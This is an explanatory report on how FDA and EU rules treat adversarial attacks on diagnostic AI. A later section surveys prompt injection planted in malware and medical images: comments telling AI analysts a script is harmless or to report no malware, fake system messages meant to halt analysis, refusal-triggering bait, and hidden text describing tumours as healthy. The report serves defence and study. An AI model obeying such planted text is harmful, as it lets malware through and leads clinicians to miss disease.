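Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and new applications have had to comply with it since 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a broad view of which devices can connect to the internet. Under its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port is enough, so nearly all diagnostic AI software should qualify.

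The manufacturer of a cyber device has three main duties:

- Submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities that come to light after sale, with procedures for disclosing them.
- Maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", and release patches. Critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible, and other unacceptable ones need one on a regular schedule.
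- Provide a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.

Breaking the second duty is a prohibited act under the same law. It is less clear whether a model's weakness to adversarial examples counts as a vulnerability, which the two sides in the Cylance dispute also disagreed about. If it does, manufacturers can't completely fulfil the duty, because nobody knows how to remove the weakness. Section 524B allows but doesn't require FDA to add requirements by regulation, which could settle the matter.

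### What FDA recommends

FDA's guidance is not binding. "Should" in the guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required", and a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way. But reviewers use the guidance when they assess an application, so ignoring it is risky.

Two of the recommendations would help against altered scans. One is that manufacturers should plan for an attacker who already controls the hospital's network and can change, block or resend the data passing through it. The CT-GAN team put itself in nearly that position in one night. The other is that devices should verify that incoming data came from a known source and that nobody altered them on the way. Like a digital signature, this check would catch changes made in transit but not a patch on the camera lens.

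The recommended tests are less useful for finding adversarial examples. They include fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program many random or damaged inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. Fuzz testing would almost certainly miss adversarial scans, because they are valid files and random changes rarely mislead a model. A penetration tester could search for adversarial examples, but the list of recommended tests doesn't mention them.

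FDA also writes that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents, so it recommends judging how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Under this approach, a manufacturer can't leave adversarial examples out of its analysis just because no one has yet used them against a hospital. The rule is sensible for deciding which threats to consider, but it gives little help in deciding how much to spend on each.

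FDA's advice on product updates misses a risk from retraining. The agency considers an algorithm change unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same, and recommends less paperwork for such changes. This makes sense for most software, but retraining can make a model easier to fool without changing anything else, as happened when researchers updated the hardened Android malware detectors.

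### The AI guidance is still a draft

FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in January 2025, in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft lists seven AI risks that applications for cyber devices should address. One is "model evasion", the draft's term for attacks with adversarial examples. The others are data poisoning, model inversion or theft, data leakage, overfitting, bias and declining performance.

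FDA's web page labels the document "Not for implementation", and even a final version would contain only recommendations. Finishing it was a second-tier goal on FDA's list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it became a top priority in October 2026 for the following 12 months.

*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in the security questions FDA asks manufacturers about AI products, including some that don't connect to the internet. The firm links this to the draft and to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report from the standards body AAMI. The report lists 15 kinds of threat to medical machine learning, including adversarial evasion. However, the firm's examples of FDA's questions concern data control, poisoning and access to personal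 data, so it is unclear how often reviewers ask about evasion.

### What the European Union will require from 2028

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies a medical device that uses AI as "high-risk" if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

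This duty is binding and more specific than anything in section 524B. But the word "appropriate" leaves the manufacturer and the assessor to decide which measures a product needs and how well they must work.

The Medical Device Regulation already applies to the same products. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, but doesn't mention adversarial examples. MDCG (2025) explains how the regulation and the AI Act fit together. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board endorsed this joint guidance before the EU amended the AI Act.

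The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the necessary standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready.

The missing standards matter because they could specify how to test a model against attacks. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

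The amendment could also weaken Article 15 for medical devices. The new text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on several of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. The Medical Device Regulation doesn't mention adversarial attacks, so it would be hard to argue that it gives equal protection against them, but the Commission could decide that the regulation's general security duties are enough.

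### The rules applied to one product

In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a capsule containing a camera, which photographs the gut as it passes through. Suppose a company sells software that picks out the pictures showing possible bleeding, and a doctor looks mainly at those. If an attacker altered the pictures of a bleeding spot so that the software left them out, the doctor might never see them.

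The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that FDA has just written its rules for this kind of software into federal regulations. The software is in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and must meet "special controls", binding requirements for one type of device. These controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, neither of which is specific to deliberate attacks. If the software is also a cyber device, the manufacturer's security file for FDA would include the following.

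| Item | Status | Use against altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale | Required | Applies if a published attack on the model counts as a vulnerability |
| Security processes and patches | Required | Depends on what the manufacturer chooses to do |
| List of software components | Required | Reveals components with known flaws |
| Analysis of possible attacks | Recommended | Should include someone altering pictures on the network |
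| Checks on the source of incoming data | Recommended | Detects changes made in transit |
| Fuzz and penetration tests | Recommended | Unlikely to find adversarial examples unless testers look for them |
| Assessment of model evasion | Recommended in the draft only | Addresses the attack directly |

The list of components, which FDA recommends giving to customers, could also help an attacker. If it named a public pretrained network, the attacker would know which substitute model to use. Bortsova and colleagues advised developers to keep such details private for this reason. The list is still worth having because hospitals need it to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them, and such flaws are a more familiar threat than adversarial attacks.

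From August 2028, a manufacturer selling the same product in Europe would also have to assess and reduce the risk from adversarial examples. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the instructions for use would have to state the product's tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A hospital could then compare products, but only if manufacturers used similar tests.

If a researcher publishes an attack on the software after its release, US rules require the manufacturer to follow its plan for assessing the problem. If the manufacturer judges that the attack could cause uncontrolled risks, it must provide an update as soon as possible. It could start checking where the images came from, or retrain the model on attacked images and test its accuracy again. The FDA recommends tracking how many vulnerabilities the manufacturer fixes, how quickly it fixes them and how long the updates take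 to reach customers, but these figures don't measure how often the updated model can still be fooled.

No particular error rate would automatically make the manufacturer fail, before or after the update. A useful limit would also have to specify the attacker. In experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, the same kind of attack on a retinal model reduced the AUC from 0.94 to zero with one substitute model and only to 0.80 with another. A company free to choose its own test could report the 0.80.

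### Whether a regulator has acted on such an attack

No well-known refusal of authorisation, recall or safety warning was based on an adversarial attack against a diagnostic model. This is only weak evidence that regulators have never dealt with one. The FDA publishes the devices it authorises but generally not the applications it turns down, and a recall notice for wrong results might not mention a deliberate attack even if someone suspected it.

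In principle, FDA can reject an application because of poor security. It gives the example of software that relays patient alarms to nurses but lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer couldn't supply adequate test data, FDA would probably refuse to clear the product. FDA has also issued a safety warning about SweynTooth, a group of flaws in the Bluetooth software of many devices. Both examples involve ordinary security weaknesses, not adversarial attacks on models.

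The closest known case is BD's bulletin about the Cylance bypass, but the manufacturer issued it itself, and the vulnerable model was a malware detector.

### Whether adversarial testing should be compulsory

Abtahi and colleagues write that regulators rarely require tests of adversarial robustness, and they want such tests to be part of a broader defence. They are mainly concerned with corrupted training data. Using hypothetical scenarios, they estimate that hospitals would often need six to 12 months to notice such an attack because the errors would resemble ordinary bias or changes in the patient population. Attacks that alter images could also produce errors that look like ordinary mistakes, in which case incident reports would be a poor way to find out how vulnerable a product is.

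*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* calls for compulsory tests with standard benchmarks and certificates. A compulsory pass mark could be harmful, because in the paper's own results adversarial training reduced the success of evasion attacks by 58% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12%. These figures are poorly supported, since the experiment it describes corrupted the training data and the paper gives few details of any evasion attack. But other studies have found a similar loss of accuracy.

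Suppose a product reads N scans a year and a defence lowers its accuracy on clean scans by c. The defence also lowers the success rate of attacks from p₁ to p₂, and attackers alter A scans a year. If every error does the same harm, the defence helps patients only when

A × (p₁ − p₂) > N × c.

If the defence lowers accuracy by one percentage point, it causes 1,000 extra errors in 100,000 scans a year. If it also cuts the attackers' success rate from 80% to 30%, they would have to alter more than 2,000 of those scans, or 2%, before it prevented more errors than it caused. Nobody has documented such an attack on a hospital, so a pass mark that forced companies to accept this trade would probably hurt more patients than it protected.

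The case for spending the money on general security is also strong. Ransomware has already contributed to a patient's death, and encryption, backups and digital signatures protect against many kinds of attack. A product could pass a standard test and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

The device industry's published objections are about duplicate requirements rather than value for money. Two large trade associations called FDA's draft guidance at least partly redundant, according to McCarty (2025), *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*. MedTech Europe wanted the EU to apply its AI requirements through device law alone, as it explains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Neither objection is specifically about adversarial testing, which existing security tests hardly duplicate.

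Much of the disagreement goes away if regulators require a test but set no pass mark. Running known attacks on a finished model takes some computing time and expert work, but it doesn't lower the model's accuracy or stop a hospital from encrypting its network. To make the results comparable, regulators would have to specify how much the attacker may change each image and ask for at least two results, one for an attacker who has the model and one for an attacker who has only a poor substitute. They would do best to start with products whose results no clinician checks, because a misled model is most likely to leave a patient's illness undetected there.

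## Planted text aimed at language models that read files and scans

Security staff now use language models to work out what suspicious programs do, and researchers are testing whether such models can interpret medical images. Because these models take instructions in ordinary language, an attacker can try to mislead one by writing text into the file or image it examines. This is a form of prompt injection. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) dates the discovery of prompt injection to 2022.

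### How planted text differs from a perturbation

Most programs are too large for a language model to read whole, so other software extracts details such as readable text and the names of imported functions and passes them to the model with the analyst's request. The model receives everything as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell the analyst's instructions from the file's contents, so it may follow a sentence in the file that reads like an instruction.

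To plant text, an attacker only has to write something that a model might take for an instruction. This doesn't require the gradients, substitute models or repeated queries used to make the perturbations in earlier sections, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model will read the text, or whether any will. Like the game text that fooled Cylance, planted text doesn't have to affect how the program runs. This suits attackers who prefer methods that take little effort. However, they can't calculate in advance whether the text will work, and anyone who opens the file can read it.

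Attackers can also search for effective wording automatically. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which Crawford and colleagues used such a search to find text that misled an AI analysis tool even after they compiled the text into a program. The text in the real malware described below seems to have been written by hand.

### Planted text in real malware

The earliest example found by Talos, Cisco's security research group, is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. According to Fetterman, who works at Talos, a comment at the top, meant for AI tools, describes the script as harmless and only generating prime numbers, although it contains no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, the comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers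 uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor who teaches people to simulate attacks.

Someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a better-known example, Skynet, to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as an unfinished program that collected some files and printed them to the screen instead of sending them to anyone. It contained one planted instruction for a language model to forget its task, behave like a calculator and report that it had found no malware.

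Check Point tried the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025) lists the models as GPT-4.1 and Check Point's own language model, but it too reports that the attempt failed. Nobody knows whether the author meant it as a serious attack, an experiment or a joke.

By the summer of 2026, planted text had also appeared in software supply-chain attacks, in which criminals hide malware in packages that programmers download to use in their own products. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) summarises several cases. In the Hades campaign, malicious Python packages contained false system instructions and text meant to trigger a model's safety rules. The planted text included an instruction to report the package as clean. A JavaScript package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently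 so that a model would reach its limit on how much text it can read before getting to the malicious code.

The most elaborate known example is macOS.Gaslight, a program that gives an attacker control of a Mac and can steal browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) attributes it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 false system messages that report problems such as expired credentials, a full disk and a lack of memory. Their layout imitates the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate a sample from the tool's own instructions. The messages appear designed to convince an AI analyst that its session is failing, so that it stops early or refuses to continue.

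In a later case, attackers tried to exploit a model's safety training. ESET found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in it asked for help building a nuclear weapon, presumably so that an AI scanner would refuse the request and never examine the rest of the script. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that the group passes some of its targets to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence. At least some capable attackers therefore seem to expect their targets to use language models as part of their defences.

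### Whether any of it worked

Nobody appears to have shown that Gaslight's text stopped an AI analyst. SentinelLABS describes what the messages were designed to do but reports no test of them. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the manipulation as successful, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports and offers no separate evidence.

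None of the static engines on VirusTotal detected Gaslight when SentinelLABS published its analysis. That is little evidence of whether the planted text works, because static engines don't follow instructions and often miss new malware.

There is better evidence that some planted text can work. Fetterman examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is a poor rate for an attacker who depends on a single file, but adding a comment takes almost no effort.

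*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared direct commands with a false story that presented the malware as legitimate software. The test used 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified before any change. Adding direct commands did not make the model call any of them harmless, but adding the false story made it call 30 of them harmless.

| Model | Windows programs rated harmless | Windows programs rated below "malicious" | Linux programs rated harmless | Linux programs rated below "malicious" |
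|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

A rating of "suspicious" instead of "malicious" can still help an attacker if analysts deal with the most serious alarms first. But the table may exaggerate this effect for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers chose the 35 Windows programs based on Gemini's verdicts, so the other two models might have rated some of them only suspicious even without the story.

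The same alterations caused Windows Defender to miss 10 of the 39 Windows programs it had detected before. Choi and colleagues think the added material changed the file's measurable properties, since Defender does not interpret the story. They assumed the altered programs still worked because they had left the executable code unchanged, but they did not run the programs to check.

Skynet's failure is therefore weak evidence that language models are safe from planted text. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted every direct command in this test but was misled by most of the false stories. Unlike a command to abandon its task, a false story gives the model misleading evidence while it carries the task out.

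### Instructions hidden in medical images

Planted text can also mislead models that read scans. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four general-purpose models that accept images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, pictures from inside the digestive tract and microscope images of tissue. They ran 594 attacks, using planted instructions to describe the organ as healthy.

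The researchers put the instruction in the written question, in the image or in another image shown just before it. Text in an image was either easy to see, tiny or almost the same shade as its background. A doctor judged whether each answer had missed the cancer.

| Model | Cancers missed without planted text | Cancers missed with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
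| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Hiding the text made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it weakened the attack on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers when the text was easy to see and 14% when it was faint. It missed more than 14% with no planted text at all, so the faint text probably had no effect on it. Every patient in the study had cancer, so the results do not show whether planted text could make the models report cancer in healthy people.

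Clusmann and colleagues tried two simple defences. One reminded the model to follow high ethical standards, and the other used a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer. For three of the models, the defences didn't help, either alone or together. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. A second copy of the same model is a weak safeguard because it reads the same planted text and probably has the same weaknesses.

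These four models are long out of date. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that accuracy rose from 45% for a GPT-4 model from 2023 to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with further progress by late 2025. The miss rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to today's models. But a model that reads images better isn't necessarily harder to mislead. GPT-4o missed fewer cancers than Claude 3 Opus when the images had no planted text, but more when they did.

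### Tests in 2026

In February 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, including two researchers from the cancer study, tested newer models on 100 short video clips of operations and bowel examinations (*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*). The models had to answer questions such as whether there was visible bleeding or whether a needle was still inside the patient.

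Most of the planted text imitated the display of another detection system and reported a false result, rather than giving a command. In another version, the researchers added a false statement to the written question. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | No planted text | False statement in the question | False display in the first frame only | False display throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
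| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best under every attack and sometimes warned that the text didn't match the video. Its error rate still rose from 20% to 50% when the false display stayed on screen. The same model did not follow direct commands in malware but was misled by false stories, which is further evidence that false information is harder to resist than an open command.

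The attack made models miss bleeding and also report bleeding that wasn't there. In ten clips with bleeding, a false display lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. In ten without bleeding, a display that reported bleeding lowered it from 90% to 67%, and Qwen's from 70% to 3%. A surgical team might not notice such text, because operating-room screens already show equipment readings. When the researchers disguised the text as one of these readings, o4-mini-high's accuracy on the clips with bleeding fell from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with the more obvious display. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 93% correctly.

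Asking the models to reason step by step was not a reliable defence. Under attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. These figures are rough estimates because each test used only ten clips, each run three times.

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in 2026, but the newest model they tested dated from June 2025. No published study appears to have tested planted text in medical images on the leading models of late 2026.

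Developers sometimes combine a language model with other image software, hoping one will catch the other's mistakes. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, tested this idea on 344 skin photographs. One part of their system found similar photographs with known diagnoses and took a majority vote of those diagnoses. A language model then judged whether the photograph showed cancer, and the system raised an alarm if its answer differed from the vote. The researchers added faint text stating the wrong diagnosis to every photograph.

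With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always agree. If p₁ is the share of cases in which one part is wrong and p₂ the share in which both are, the alarm catches

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

of the cases with an error. When the software searched with the whole photograph, both parts were wrong in 35% of cases and the alarm caught 57% of those with an error. When it first cropped the photograph to the skin lesion, both were wrong in 55% of cases and the alarm caught 29%. The total share of cases with an error barely changed, at about 81% and 77%. Cropping made the planted text larger in the image used for the search, so the same text more often misled both parts.

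The meaning of the text mattered too. Text of similar size and contrast that did not mention a diagnosis had no detectable effect of this kind on the search, and neither did blur or compression. The test used small, open language models, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. But the cross-check has this weakness at any model size, because two components that read the same altered image can make the same mistake.

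### How malware and medical images differ

Malware authors write the whole file, so they can put text anywhere that doesn't stop it from running. Someone who wants to plant text in a scan has to get access to it first, and a digital signature from the scanner could reveal the addition. A similar check can't reveal text planted in malware, because the attacker included it in the original file.

Planted text is also more likely to give away a malicious file than an altered medical image. Ordinary programs have little reason to tell an AI analyst what to conclude, so a scanner can treat such a sentence as a sign of malice. Medical images often contain legitimate text, such as measurements and labels, and a false reading can look much like a real one.

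If planted text fools one malware detector, others may still catch the malware. The last safeguard for a scan is usually a clinician, who may follow the AI's wrong answer. Criminals and state-backed groups have planted text in real malware, but there appears to be no documented case of it in a real patient's images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are.

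### Treating everything in the sample as data

SentinelLABS and Fetterman both recommend that analysis tools treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. To do this, a tool keeps the analyst's request separate from the file's contents, marks those contents as untrusted and tells the model not to obey them. This is sensible, but the model still has to read the text to analyse it, so the text can influence the answer.

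Santos-Grueiro measured how much this separation helps. He planted text in 20 harmless test programs to make an AI analyst propose an unsafe action, and tried each on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Protection | Unsafe proposals, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Program's contents marked as data | 15 |
| Contents marked as data, plus a permission check outside the model | 15, all blocked |

The permission check is ordinary software that compares each proposed action with what the analyst has allowed. Planted text can't cause it to make an exception because it doesn't interpret the text. It also approved all 40 legitimate requests for the same kind of action. In a later experiment with real analysis tools, neither model proposed the unsafe action in any of 32 sessions, so an attack's success against one tool is a poor guide to the danger in another.

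A permission check can block a model's actions, but it can't stop planted text from leading the model to a wrong conclusion. If three analysis tools all find the same planted sentence, a model may count it as three pieces of evidence. In Santos-Grueiro's first experiment, a rule that counted repeated findings separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims about what a program could do. When the software recorded where each finding came from and counted repeats once, it accepted none of the false claims and all 40 true ones. The programs were simple and the software had complete records of where the findings came from, so real malware would be a harder test.

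The main limit of this defence is false stories. The model is supposed to use the file's contents as evidence, and those contents include the false claim about who made the program. Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that a file's author controlled its text and that the model should verify any claims in it. This reduced the number of malicious programs it called harmless from 29 to 15 out of 35. They therefore recommend checking such claims with separate software, for example by verifying the named company's digital signature. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest checking video for added text before it reaches the model, but in an operating room the software would have to distinguish added text from legitimate readings.

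Defenders can also filter out suspicious text. Fetterman argues that they can always detect planted text, because a model can read it only in plain form. But detection software has to recognise the text's purpose as well as its characters, and McHugh points out that an attacker can word the same request in many ways. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that such defences are often separate from the model, because a model struggles to follow instructions and screen them at the same time. According to Santos-Grueiro's summary of follow-up work by Crawford and colleagues, a filter caught all 20 attacks in lists of a program's text but only 15 of 24 planted functions in reconstructed code. Attacks designed to get past a trained classifier succeeded in 13 of 20 cases.

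Marking a file as data may also fail to prevent a refusal, since a safety filter can react to a dangerous phrase even if nobody has asked the model to act on it. The harm then depends on how the rest of the system handles the unfinished scan. Suppose planted text stops a scanner from finishing on 350 of 1,000 malicious files. If the system lets unfinished files through, all 350 reach their targets. If it sends them to a second scanner that catches 90%, only 35 do. ESET advises companies to treat a missing answer as a reason for another check and never to let a single language model decide whether code is safe, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese summary of ESET's article.
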